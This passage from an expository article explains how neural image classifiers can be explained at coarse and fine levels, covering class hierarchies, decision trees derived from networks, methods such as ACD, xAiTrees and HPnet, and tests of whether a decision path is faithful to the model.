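# Explaining a neural network's classification at coarse and fine levels: hierarchies, decision paths and faithfulness

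## Classifiers, hierarchies and explanations: the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The network outputs a class and a score, but no reason. One family of methods gives reasons at several levels, from coarse to fine, such as that the picture shows an animal and that the animal is a cat. The explanation is often a path through a tree, from a starting point where every class is possible to an end point where only one remains. The methods differ considerably in where the tree comes from and in whether the network uses it to classify.

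### From a picture to probabilities

In *NBDT*, a paper on decision trees made from neural networks, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) call all the layers of a network before the last one the backbone. The backbone turns an image's grid of pixel values into a shorter list of numbers, called features. The last layer then computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, by multiplying each feature by that class's weight for it, adding up the products and adding a constant.

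Take a network with four classes: cat, dog, car and truck. Suppose its backbone produces only three features (real ones produce hundreds or thousands), and that for one photograph of a cat they come out as 2, 1 and 0. With the constants set to zero, the last layer gives:

| Class | Weights | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 1, 0 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.59 |
| dog | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.36 |
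| car | −0.5, 1, 2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| truck | −0.5, 0.5, 2 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The last two columns show the softmax function at work. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{e^{3.0}}{e^{3.0}+e^{2.5}+e^{0.0}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.59$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that under this formula the class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all four would change nothing, and the gap of 0.5 between cat and dog makes cat about 1.65 times as probable as dog. The probabilities only compare the listed classes with each other, so a photograph of a horse would also get four numbers adding up to one. The formula also does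 not guarantee that a network is right 59 percent of the time when it outputs 0.59. That property is called calibration, and developers have to measure it on data they kept out of training.

The probabilities for cat and dog add up to 0.95, and those for the two vehicles add up to 0.05. The last layer computed all four logits in parallel, with no step that compared animals with vehicles. The 0.95 comes from grouping the classes and adding their probabilities afterwards. It can give the impression that the network first classified the picture as an animal and was then uncertain which one, but the calculation had no such stages.

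### Trees and class hierarchies

A tree begins at a root, branches at inner nodes and ends at leaves. In a decision tree, every inner node, including the root, holds a test whose result determines the next node. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who survey models that combine networks with trees, describe two common tests: whether one feature exceeds a threshold, and whether a weighted sum of features does. The leaf gives the predicted class, and the sequence of nodes from the root to that leaf is the decision path. For the four classes above, a path might run from the root to "animal" to "cat", with two tests along the way. In an ordinary decision tree, if the test at the root sends the cat to the vehicle side, no later test can bring it to the right leaf. Soft decision trees relax this by giving every branch a probability.

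A class hierarchy is also a tree, but it contains no tests. Its leaves are the classes a model can predict, its inner nodes are groups of classes, and a line from one node to the next means "is a kind of". Anyone can draw a class hierarchy over the outputs of any classifier, including one whose computation has no branches.

The usual ready-made hierarchy is WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University that groups synonyms into sets called synsets and links each set to more general ones. ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, follows this hierarchy, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes. WordNet is far more detailed than a person would want in an explanation. *Tree Methods for Hierarchical Classification in Parallel* (Heinsen, 2022) arranges WordNet 3.0 as a tree of 117,659 synsets on 20 levels. One path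 to "dog" passes through entity, physical entity, object, whole, living thing, organism, animal, chordate, vertebrate, mammal, placental, carnivore and canine, while a second goes from animal to domestic animal to dog.

WordNet is therefore not strictly a tree, and turning it into one means discarding some of its links. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) keeps only the deepest parent of each synset and breaks ties alphabetically. For "dog", that rule would keep canine and drop domestic animal. The choice is harmless for most purposes, but it means that the path to a class depends partly on how the tree was prepared.

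A hierarchy's depth and balance also cause problems. The original hierarchy in *Label Granularity Skew in Federated Learning with Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) is excessively deep, and most of its groups contain fewer than five subgroups, so the method merges levels before using it. *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026) tried cutting WordNet off at a fixed depth to divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into about ten groups, but most of the classes fell into one group, "animal". Assigning an image to that group explains very little, because most of the classes remain possible.

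The alternative is to learn the hierarchy. *Coarse-to-Fine* groups classes whose names lie close together in CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one space, and gets groups of similar size. Wan and colleagues group classes that have similar weights in the classifier's last layer. In the table above, cat and dog differ in a single weight, and so do car and truck, so this procedure would recover animals and vehicles without a dictionary. The learned groups can also differ from a dictionary's. Wan and colleagues point out that WordNet puts birds nearer to cats than to planes, whereas in photographs birds and planes both appear against the sky. A tree learned from weights may well pair bird with plane. This pairing is informative about the network but awkward to put into words, since a learned group has no name until a person gives it one.

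### Hierarchical features and hierarchical decisions

Deep networks have a hierarchy of their own, which is easy to confuse with the kind just described. In the standard account, given by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer of features typically detects edges at particular places and angles, the second detects small arrangements of edges, the third assembles these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces an example through the weights of InceptionV1, an image network. One unit in a middle layer detects cars by combining features for windows at the top of its receptive field with features for wheels at the bottom.

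The levels in a hierarchy like this are parts and wholes, whereas those in a class hierarchy are kinds and subkinds. For example, a wheel is part of a car, and a car is a kind of vehicle. A network can build up the part-whole relation layer by layer without ever computing the class relation. Each picture passes through every layer of an ordinary layered network, but only through the nodes on its own path in a decision tree.

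Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, based their method on this contrast. They write that their tree "does not rely on hierarchical features, it relies on hierarchical decisions instead". A decision tree is easy to explain because a prediction depends on a short sequence of choices, each made directly on the input. A unit in the middle of a network is harder to explain because its contribution depends on what all the other units in its layer are doing. A network can also reach reliable answers by adding up a very large number of weak regularities, some of which are accidents of the training set. Frosst and Hinton concluded that it was wise to give up on explaining a classification unit by unit.

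Olah and colleagues disagree with that conclusion. After spending thousands of hours studying individual units, they hold that most are understandable. But their findings also show why a network's units don't directly give a readable tree. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property shared by all three when they used feature visualisation. In the layer after the car detector, the car feature is spread over several units that seem to serve mainly as dog detectors. Units like these don't show where the network separates animals from vehicles.

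Mathematically, however, any network can be rewritten as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs, as Aytekin (2022) showed in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so for a given picture each unit is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula. A tree can therefore test the units one after another and store the matching formula at each leaf.

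Such a tree is exact but unreadable, partly because of its size. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed for a related type of network that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so thirty neurons allow about a billion. The tests are also hard to interpret, because each one checks whether a weighted sum is positive, and nothing makes them match distinctions such as animal versus vehicle. Methods that offer a short path with named steps have to get the shortness and the names from something other than the exact tree, so their explanations can differ from what the network computes.

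### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

The kind of gap to expect depends on how the explanation is produced. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into post-hoc methods and self-interpretable networks. Post-hoc methods run a separate explainer on a trained network, while self-interpretable networks have the explanation built into their structure and produce it together with the prediction.

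TREPAN is an early post-hoc method from the 1990s. As Li and colleagues describe it, TREPAN labels examples with the trained network's predictions and then grows a decision tree to reproduce those labels. Success is measured by fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Because the method does not use the network's intermediate layers, a tree could score 100 percent even if its tests corresponded to nothing in the network. Ji and colleagues say more generally that post-hoc methods struggle to capture how a trained model processes its input.

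Building the explanation into the network removes one source of error, since no second model has to imitate the first. But Ji and colleagues warn that in networks designed to output each feature's contribution, having a separate structure for the explanation doesn't guarantee that the explanation is meaningful, because the values in that structure may encode spurious correlations. The built-in explanation may also cover only a small part of the network. Wan and colleagues replace a network's last layer with a tree and keep the backbone, so the decision path shows how the tree uses the features but not how the backbone produces them.

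Frosst and Hinton's method fits neither description neatly. They use a trained network to train a decision tree, then use the tree in place of the network. They say the tree imitates the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". The path through the tree is a built-in explanation of the tree's own predictions. Frosst and Hinton do not offer it as an explanation of the original network, for which it would be post-hoc.

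### What several levels are good for

One way to investigate why a classifier failed is to use a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected the output. Wan and colleagues object that such a map leaves out how the network reached its decision. If a network labels a terrier as a truck, the map may show that the dog's outline mattered, but it can't show whether the network confused animals with vehicles or only had trouble telling dog breeds apart. Those failures need different fixes. A level-by-level explanation would locate the error, provided the levels correspond to something in the network.

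Having several levels also makes it possible to act on part of an answer. In the worked example, the choice between cat and dog is uncertain but the choice of animal over vehicle is not, and "animal" is enough for a driver who has to brake. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that models which take both pictures and text handle coarse categories reasonably well but are much less reliable among closely related ones. A system that falls back on the coarse answer needs good calibration to do so at the right times, and its levels must agree. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) likewise calls for predictions that cohere across levels and a classifier that can detect when the fine distinction is ambiguous.

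Vision-language models often classify an image correctly at the finest level but get a coarser level wrong. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, put about a million four-choice questions to such models, asking separately about each level of a taxonomy. They compared how often a model got the finest label right with how often it got every level right for the same picture. On plants, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 63 percent on the finest label and 36 percent on whole paths. BioCLIP2, a specialist model for biology, scored 95 percent and 38 percent. Some gap was likely, because each additional level is another chance for error. But a species belongs to only one genus and one family, so a model that worked out the coarser labels from the species would show no gap. These models evidently did not use their fine answer in giving the coarse one, and a reader who checked each level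 would have caught errors that the finest label alone did not reveal.

Developers can force the levels to agree. Heinsen notes that picking the best class at each level separately can yield nonsense, such as "dog" at one level and "curious cat" at the next, and recommends allowing only paths that exist in the tree. Heinsen also describes a simpler approach, which is to predict only the leaf and look up its ancestors. The resulting path is always consistent, but its coarse steps add no information to the leaf. Starting from the leaf can also give a different path than starting from the root. Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 for cat, 0.28 for dog, 0.40 for car and 0.02 for truck. The most probable leaf is car, so its path runs through "vehicle". But the animals total 0.58, so starting at the root and taking the more probable branch each time leads to "cat".

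For the cat photograph in the table, both procedures give the same path, from the root to "animal" to "cat". We cannot tell from the path alone which procedure produced it, or whether the network made either choice. A level-by-level account may describe the computation that led to the answer, or it may only match the result.

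## What can be coarse or fine: parts of the input and class labels

In the path from "animal" to "cat", the answer becomes more specific at each step. Many explanations that also go by the name "hierarchical" or "multi-level" keep a single answer, such as "cat" or "positive review", and divide the evidence for it into larger and smaller pieces. A reader who confuses the two can mistake a rough outline of the evidence for a general answer. The granularity of an explanation is how coarse or fine its units are, and at least four kinds of thing can serve as units:

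| What has levels | Coarse unit | Fine unit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | sentence, large region | word, small patch | Which parts of the input raised or lowered the score for this label? |
| Class label | animal | capuchin | Why this class and not the others beside it in the hierarchy? |
| Concept | patterned | striped | Which nameable properties did the network respond to? |
| Internal feature | car detector | wheel detector | Which units inside the network contributed? |

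Many concepts can apply to one picture, but only one class label at the leaves of a hierarchy can be right. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* gives an example of internal features. Its tree breaks down the late layers of a trained image network into object parts and shows, for each prediction, which parts activate which filters (units that detect one pattern anywhere in the picture) and how much each part adds to the score.

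Input parts and class labels can each be coarse or fine, independently of each other. A small patch of fur may be enough for the coarse label "animal", while a fine label such as "western gull" may depend on the outline of the whole bird.

### Words, phrases and sentences

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which explains a prediction the network has already made using smaller and larger parts of the input. ACD builds a tree with single words or small image patches at the bottom and the whole input at the top, and gives every node a score for the predicted label.

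To score a group of words, ACD splits each number inside the network into two shares. One share, β, is credited to the group, and the other, γ, to the rest of the input. The two shares have to add up to the real value at every layer, so for a logit g(x) at the end of the network:

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

The group's score is β(x). Weighted sums are simple to split because the weights can multiply each share separately. ACD divides the layer's added constant in proportion to the size of the two results. The ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can be split in more than one way. ACD assigns the group whatever the unit would output if it received only the group's share, and assigns the rest of the input the difference. Suppose a unit receives 2 from "very good" and −3 from "not". The total is −1, so the unit outputs zero. ACD records 2 for "very good", which the unit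 would have output without "not", and −2 for "not", so the shares add up to the actual output of zero.

An ACD score therefore depends partly on what would have happened without the other words, and a different rule would divide the same logit differently. Singh and colleagues changed the rules for ReLUs and constants because an earlier version performed badly on deep image networks.

The procedure builds the tree from the bottom up, starting with a queue of all the single words ranked by score. It takes the highest-ranked word, along with any that have nearly as high a score, and puts them in the tree. It then forms candidate groups by adding one neighbouring word to each word or group it has just taken. These candidates join the queue, ranked by interaction score, which is a candidate's own score minus that of the word or group it came from. For text, these steps repeat until the tree includes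 every word.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with the phrase "not very good". With invented scores for positive sentiment, it might go like this:

| Group | Score | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.2 | |
| very | 0.3 | |
| good | 1.0 | |
| very good | 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 |
| not very good | −1.5 | −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5 |

"Good" has the highest score and enters the tree first. Adding "very" raises the score by 1.0, more than any other option in the queue, so "very good" comes next. Adding "not" lowers the score by 3.5, so the full phrase enters last. The tree shows that the sign changes when "not" is added to "very good", even though the three single-word scores add up to 1.1, which would suggest a positive phrase. The name "interaction score" is a little loose, since it includes the new word's own score. Of the 1.0 gained by adding "very", 0.3 is the word's own score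 and 0.7 comes from the combination.

When the group is the whole sentence, nothing is left for γ and β equals the full logit, so the top of the tree always matches the network's output. The nodes below it have no such guarantee, and their order is not the order of the network's computation. The network here was an LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time, normally from left to right. It would have processed "not" before "very good", whereas the tree adds "not" last.

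The tree can still help to locate an error. In one film review that the LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD correctly gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative one to a longer phrase about the cast's failure to lift the film "out of the ordinary". The score became wrong only when ACD merged the phrases, which suggests that the network had learned to combine them badly. A list of scores for single words would not have revealed this.

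Singh and colleagues also tested whether the trees were stable. They altered images of handwritten digits with five kinds of adversarial attack, which make small changes designed to cause misclassification, and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.76, against 0.13 to 0.26 when they used the same merging procedure but scored groups by blanking them out. They conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and is largely immune to noise. I'd be wary of counting this as evidence of faithfulness, though, because the noise did affect the network, and an explanation that barely changes when the prediction changes may be leaving out whatever changed it.

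### Regions inside larger regions

For images, Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2026), in *Explaining with Trees*, construct the tree before they score anything. Their framework, xAiTrees, has four steps:

1. Merge similar pixels into small regions and similar regions into larger ones, until one region covers the picture. Similarity can come from visible edges, which suit a human viewer, or from a map of the pixels that most affect the network.
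2. Hide each sufficiently large region in turn and record how the network's output changes.
3. Find the regions whose effect stands out from that of the regions just above and below them in the tree. The measure of how far a region stands out is its persistence.
4. Add up persistence from the top of the resulting tree downwards, so that a small region inherits importance from the regions that contain it, and display the regions above a chosen total.

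The last step helps when a photograph shows both a dog and its owner. Eyes may matter for the label "dog", so a map of small regions could highlight the owner's eyes as well as the dog's. If the dog's face as a whole matters for the label and the owner's does not, only the dog's eyes receive extra importance from the face they belong to.

The figures here come from the 2024 preprint of *Reasoning with trees*, which explains the predictions of two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet18, on 512 photographs of cats and dogs and on 10,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection. The main test measured how often the predicted class changed when the regions that each method ranked as most important were hidden. The comparison included LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses as regions are hidden; Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from a late layer; and plain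 occlusion, which hides patches without using a tree.

| Class changed after hiding the top regions | Cats and dogs, VGG-16 | Cats and dogs, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best xAiTrees version | 63% | 55% | 49% | 41% |
| LIME | 7% | 7% | 31% | 29% |
| Grad-CAM | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Plain occlusion | 5% | 6% | 13% | 17% |

Grad-CAM's 47 percent means little, because in that setting it hid almost the entire picture in most cases. On cats and dogs, the preprint reports that the best xAiTrees version for VGG-16 had only about a fifth of plain occlusion's average effect per hidden pixel, so part of its advantage seems to come from hiding more. A different version, which measures how far a picture falls when all the pictures are ranked by their score for the class, changed the class in 56 percent of cases and had a slightly larger effect per pixel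 than plain occlusion.

A second test kept only the important regions and hid everything else. On cats and dogs with VGG-16, the class changed for 4 percent of pictures with the best xAiTrees version and 16 percent with LIME. This result is harder to attribute to large masks, although showing more of the picture makes it easier to keep the class. In both tests the network classifies pictures with large blank areas, which may be unlike anything in its training data, so the blank areas could have caused some of the changes.

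*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) scores a similar tree of image regions with Shapley values, which divide credit by averaging what a region adds to many combinations of the others. They report that following the image's own structure gives regions that fit the objects better and takes less computation. In all these methods, regions higher in the tree cover a larger area, but the class label stays the same.

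### A separate explanation for each class level

In *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead use class labels that range from coarse to fine. Their network, HPnet, classifies a picture and gives visual evidence at every level of a predefined class hierarchy. The hierarchy's leaves are 15 ImageNet classes, and the groups above them include animals, primates, vehicles, weapons and everyday objects.

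The evidence comes from prototypes. A prototype is a learned reference feature to which the network compares each new picture. HPnet's backbone turns a picture into a grid of patches, each described by 32 numbers. During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the right class, so that a person can look at the source image. (Whether the person then sees in it what the network responds to is a separate matter.)

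Every parent class, including the root, has its own prototype layer, with eight prototypes for each child. A parent with three children therefore has 24, although some may turn out to be identical. For a prototype p and patches z, the similarity score is:

$$s(p) = \max_{z}\; \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

The double bars denote the distance between patch and prototype, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of log 2, about 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.25 gives log 5, about 1.61. The formula takes the maximum, so only the best-matching patch affects the score, and the network can mark that patch's location on the picture.

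The layer then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a logit for each child. For example, when HPnet misclassified a revolver as an everyday object, the most similar prototype had a similarity of 1.61 and a weight of 1.88, so it added about 3.0 to the logit for "everyday object". Anyone investigating the mistake can start by looking at which other pictures match that prototype.

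Softmax turns the logits in each layer into probabilities for the children of that parent. Multiplying along a path gives the probability of a leaf:

$$P(\text{capuchin}) = P(\text{animal}) \times P(\text{primate} \mid \text{animal}) \times P(\text{capuchin} \mid \text{primate})$$

The vertical bar means "given". If the three probabilities were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the result would be about 0.60.

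The formula also holds for classifiers that are not hierarchical, such as the ordinary network from the cat example, where the probability of cat (0.59) equals the probability of animal (0.95) times the probability of cat given animal (0.62). HPnet differs because it computes each factor in a separate layer with its own prototypes. But all the layers share one backbone, which the prototypes do not explain.

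Hase and colleagues compared HPnet with plain VGG-16 and with a prototype network that has no class levels. They also tested whether the networks could assign images from 15 ImageNet classes absent from training, such as forklifts and revolvers, to the correct coarse group.

| Accuracy | Fine label, known classes | Coarse label, known classes | Coarse label, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.2% | 92.8% | 62.3% |
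| Flat prototype network | 81.6% | 92.6% | 60.2% |
| HPnet | 82.6% | 93.6% | 62.2% |

These are averages over five trained copies of each network. HPnet started from the weights of the best VGG-16, which had reached 84.9 percent on fine labels, so adding the prototypes lowered accuracy by about 2.3 points relative to that network. Guessing would give about 17 percent in the last column, so all three networks transferred a good deal to unseen classes. VGG-16 has no coarse stage, so Hase and colleagues added up the probabilities of the classes in each group to get its coarse answers. That worked as well as HPnet's dedicated layers, so the case for those layers depends on the explanations they provide.

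HPnet can also be extended to recognise that a picture shows an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, for example. An additional classifier for each parent class separates known child classes from new ones. The version that Hase and colleagues used in their examples was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In one example, HPnet classified a forklift as a vehicle, with a wheel as the strongest evidence, and the additional classifier marked it as new.

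### Each level answers a different contrastive question

A contrastive question asks why one thing is the case rather than another. "Why is this a capuchin?" is incomplete without an alternative, because the reasons for calling it a capuchin rather than a truck differ from the reasons for calling it a capuchin rather than a gibbon. In HPnet, the class hierarchy determines the alternatives. The root layer compares animals with vehicles and the other coarse groups, the animal layer compares primates with other animals, and the primate layer compares capuchins with gibbons and orangutans.

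The separation follows from the formula. When we divide the probability of capuchin by that of gibbon, the two upper factors cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{capuchin})}{P(\text{gibbon})} = \frac{P(\text{capuchin} \mid \text{primate})}{P(\text{gibbon} \mid \text{primate})}$$

For a given picture, the root layer therefore cannot affect which of the two primates scores higher. A feature that all primates share, such as fur, can be strong evidence for "animal" without helping to distinguish a capuchin from other primates.

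Hase and colleagues make the same point with an ambulance. Its wheels are a reason to call it a vehicle, but its siren is a better reason to call it an ambulance, since other vehicles have wheels too. One of HPnet's ambulance prototypes responds to lettering, or possibly to any dark lines on a light background, and it also responds strongly to some pictures of rifles and wine bottles. The prototype would be a poor way to recognise an ambulance among all 15 classes. It makes sense only as a way to tell ambulances from other vehicles, which can work because the root should already have given the rifles and bottles a low probability.

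Both the alternatives and the explanation depend on the tree. In *Multi-Grained Interpretable Network for Image Recognition*, Yang, Wen and Mian (2022) learned the tree from the prototypes of a trained flat network. They averaged each class's prototypes, giving more weight to those that mattered more in the last layer, and then repeatedly merged the most similar classes. They cut the resulting tree at two distances to get two intermediate levels. One branch runs from birds to seabirds to gulls to the western gull.

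Every node in the tree has its own prototypes, and the network extracts features at a different scale for each level. According to Yang and colleagues, the network first chooses a coarse group and then passes the image to that group's classifier. This is hard routing, in which only one branch affects the next choice, as in an ordinary decision tree.

In one example, the northern cardinal, the pine grosbeak and the summer tanager share a group. The prototypes at the coarsest level show vivid feathers, those at the next level divide birds by colour, and the finest ones separate the three red species, for instance by the cardinal's red and black head. Taxonomists group them differently, since the pine grosbeak is a finch and the other two belong to the cardinal family. But contrasting a bird with other red birds is probably more useful to someone who wants to know how the network avoids confusing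 similar birds.

The tree slightly improved accuracy over the flat prototype network. On a standard set of 200 bird species, accuracy rose from 78.0 to 78.8 percent with one backbone and from 79.2 to 81.2 with another. On 196 types of car, it rose from 87.4 to 89.2 and from 86.1 to 87.4. But the network with the tree started from the weights of a trained flat one, so some of the gain could come from the additional training. Black-box networks of the time were still somewhat more accurate, at about 83 percent on the birds and nearly 93 on the cars.

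### Stopping at a coarse label

When class labels have levels, a classifier can also give a less specific answer. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019) notes that "dog" is often better than a wrong "Alaskan Malamute". But a classifier that always chose the safest label would answer every time with the root of the hierarchy, which is correct but useless.

*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice of how specific a label to give as an optimisation problem. Its classifier is designed to give as much information as possible while keeping its error rate below a fixed limit. Information is usually measured by how far an answer narrows down the possible classes. With four classes, "cat" leaves one and gives 2 bits, "animal" leaves two and gives 1 bit, and the root leaves all four and gives 0 bits.

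One way to solve such a problem is to give each node a value, (information + λ) × probability, and to answer with the node whose value is highest. The number λ is the reward for being right at all. For the cat photograph from before, with probabilities of 0.59 for cat and 0.95 for animal, the values are:

| λ | cat | animal | root | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0 | cat |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1 | animal |
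| 30 | 18.88 | 29.45 | 30 | root |

Raising λ makes the classifier give coarser labels more often, so a developer can increase it until errors on held-out pictures are rare enough. A label counts as correct if it is the true leaf or any of its ancestors. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) uses the same rule.

*CHiQPM* (2025) combines this option with an explanation. The classifier moves through its hierarchy and returns a set of related classes when it can't narrow the answer to one. It determines the size of the set with a form of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples kept out of training to set a threshold so that the set contains the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the sets were about as efficient as those from methods that may mix unrelated classes. The explanation and the fallback use the same levels,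 so a person can see which distinction the classifier did not make.

### When the label is right and the reason is not

A correct coarse label can depend on something other than the object. In one of HPnet's examples, the network correctly classified a rifle as a weapon. The second most active prototype matched the trigger, but the fourth matched the hand holding the rifle. A hand is reasonable evidence in a collection where people often hold weapons, but it would also count towards "weapon" in an image of someone holding a telephone. ACD revealed a similar reliance on context in a network that correctly recognised an ice hockey puck. The network distinguished "puck" from its other leading candidates only once ACD merged the patch containing the puck with one showing a player's skates.

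Rodrigues and colleagues created such cases deliberately. They trained one network on dogs of all kinds and on cats that always appeared on cushions. If that network classifies a cat on a cushion as a cat, the path from "animal" to "cat" is correct at both levels but doesn't show whether the network relied on the cushion. A map of the important regions can show this, although fewer than one in five volunteers named the cushion even with the most successful method.

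Region scores for a single label can be misleading in a different way. Suppose that in a four-class training set the animals were mostly photographed on grass and the vehicles mostly on roads. A network might then use grass to recognise animals and ears to tell cats from dogs. If we hide each region in turn in a picture of a cat, the probabilities might change like this (the figures in the last two rows are invented):

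| | P(animal) | P(cat given animal) | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Grass hidden | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Ears hidden | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

A method that scores regions only for the label "cat" would give the grass and the ears the same importance. Splitting the probability by class level shows that the grass supports "animal" and the ears support "cat rather than dog". Only the ears are a sensible reason, so a developer would want to fix the coarse distinction and leave the fine one alone. This test needs regions to locate the evidence and class levels to identify which distinction the evidence supports. It works on an ordinary network because the probabilities at each level are sums and ratios of the network's outputs.

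Giving the coarse label instead would not fix this fault. In pictures from the same collection, grass does indicate an animal, so the answer "animal" would pass a calibration check on them. The same network could label a truck parked in a field "animal" with just as much confidence.

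## What it means for a level-by-level explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend and an explanation for it. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

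A path from "animal" to "cat" is plausible because people sort animals in much the same way. They would find it just as convincing if a program had looked it up in WordNet after the network answered. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They also don't accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the answer, although the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached it.

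They apply the same standard to explanations built into a model. In their view, someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", so a tree inside a classifier needs testing as much as one added afterwards.

### Output, routing and computation

Someone who offers a decision path as an explanation may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the tree is faithful to the output, meaning that it gives the same predictions as the model. The second is that the path is faithful to the routing, meaning that it determined the prediction, so changing the choice at a node changes the prediction as the tree implies. The third is that the path is faithful to the computation, meaning that its steps correspond to internal states that play the same causal role in the network.

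The four-class network from the worked example shows how far apart these claims are. If we call its three features f₁, f₂ and f₃, the logits are:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{cat} &= f_1 + f_2 \\ \text{dog} &= f_1 + 0.5f_2 \\ \text{car} &= -0.5f_1 + f_2 + 2f_3 \\ \text{truck} &= -0.5f_1 + 0.5f_2 + 2f_3\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting one line from another shows that cat beats car, and dog beats truck, exactly when 1.5f₁ is greater than 2f₃. Cat beats dog, and car beats truck, exactly when f₂ is positive (features can be negative in this example). Two tests therefore settle the answer, and a tree can apply them in either order:

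| | Test at the root | Test at the next node | Path for the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | Is 1.5f₁ greater than 2f₃? | Is f₂ positive? | root, cat or dog, cat |
| Tree B | Is f₂ positive? | Is 1.5f₁ greater than 2f₃? | root, cat or car, cat |

Apart from ties, both trees agree with the network on every picture, so both are perfectly faithful to its output. But Tree A begins by separating animals from vehicles, while Tree B begins by separating cats and cars from dogs and trucks. The network's last layer makes neither split, since it computes all four logits in parallel.

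Suppose a program classifies with the ordinary last layer and then prints the matching path from Tree A. The path isn't faithful to the routing, because the program never made a choice at the root. Changing the printed word "animal" to "vehicle" would leave the answer as "cat". Now suppose a developer replaces the last layer with Tree A and uses hard routing. Forcing the root to choose "vehicle" then sends the cat photograph to the node for cars and trucks, where f₂ is still 1, so the answer changes to "car". Without an intervention, the two programs always print the same path and answer.

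Even with hard routing, the path may not be faithful to the computation. The backbone might already have classified the picture as a cat and output the features 2, 1 and 0 as a code for that class. The root of the tree would then decode part of a result that the backbone had already computed.

### What the standard tests can establish

The easiest test is to count how often the tree and the model agree. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Trees A and B are a counterexample. If a tree disagrees with the model on a picture, it is wrong about the model for that picture, but we can't use agreement to tell matching trees apart.

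Consistency between levels is also easy to check. If a classifier labels an input "cat" at the fine level and "vehicle" at the coarse level, it cannot have used the hierarchy to derive either label from the other. Agreement is much less informative, because a coarse label looked up from the fine label always agrees with it.

When the tree is part of the classifier, a developer can test the routing by forcing the choice at one node and leaving everything else unchanged. Under soft routing, where each node assigns a probability to each of its children, the developer can set the probability of "vehicle" to 1 and "animal" to 0, then check that the predicted class changes to a vehicle. This tests only the tree, not the backbone that supplies its features.

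Many explanations also name evidence at each node, such as a patch of the picture. The evidence is sufficient if the model still gives its answer when it receives nothing else, and necessary if the model loses its answer when the evidence is gone. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, give the usual formulas. For n pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and a model f:

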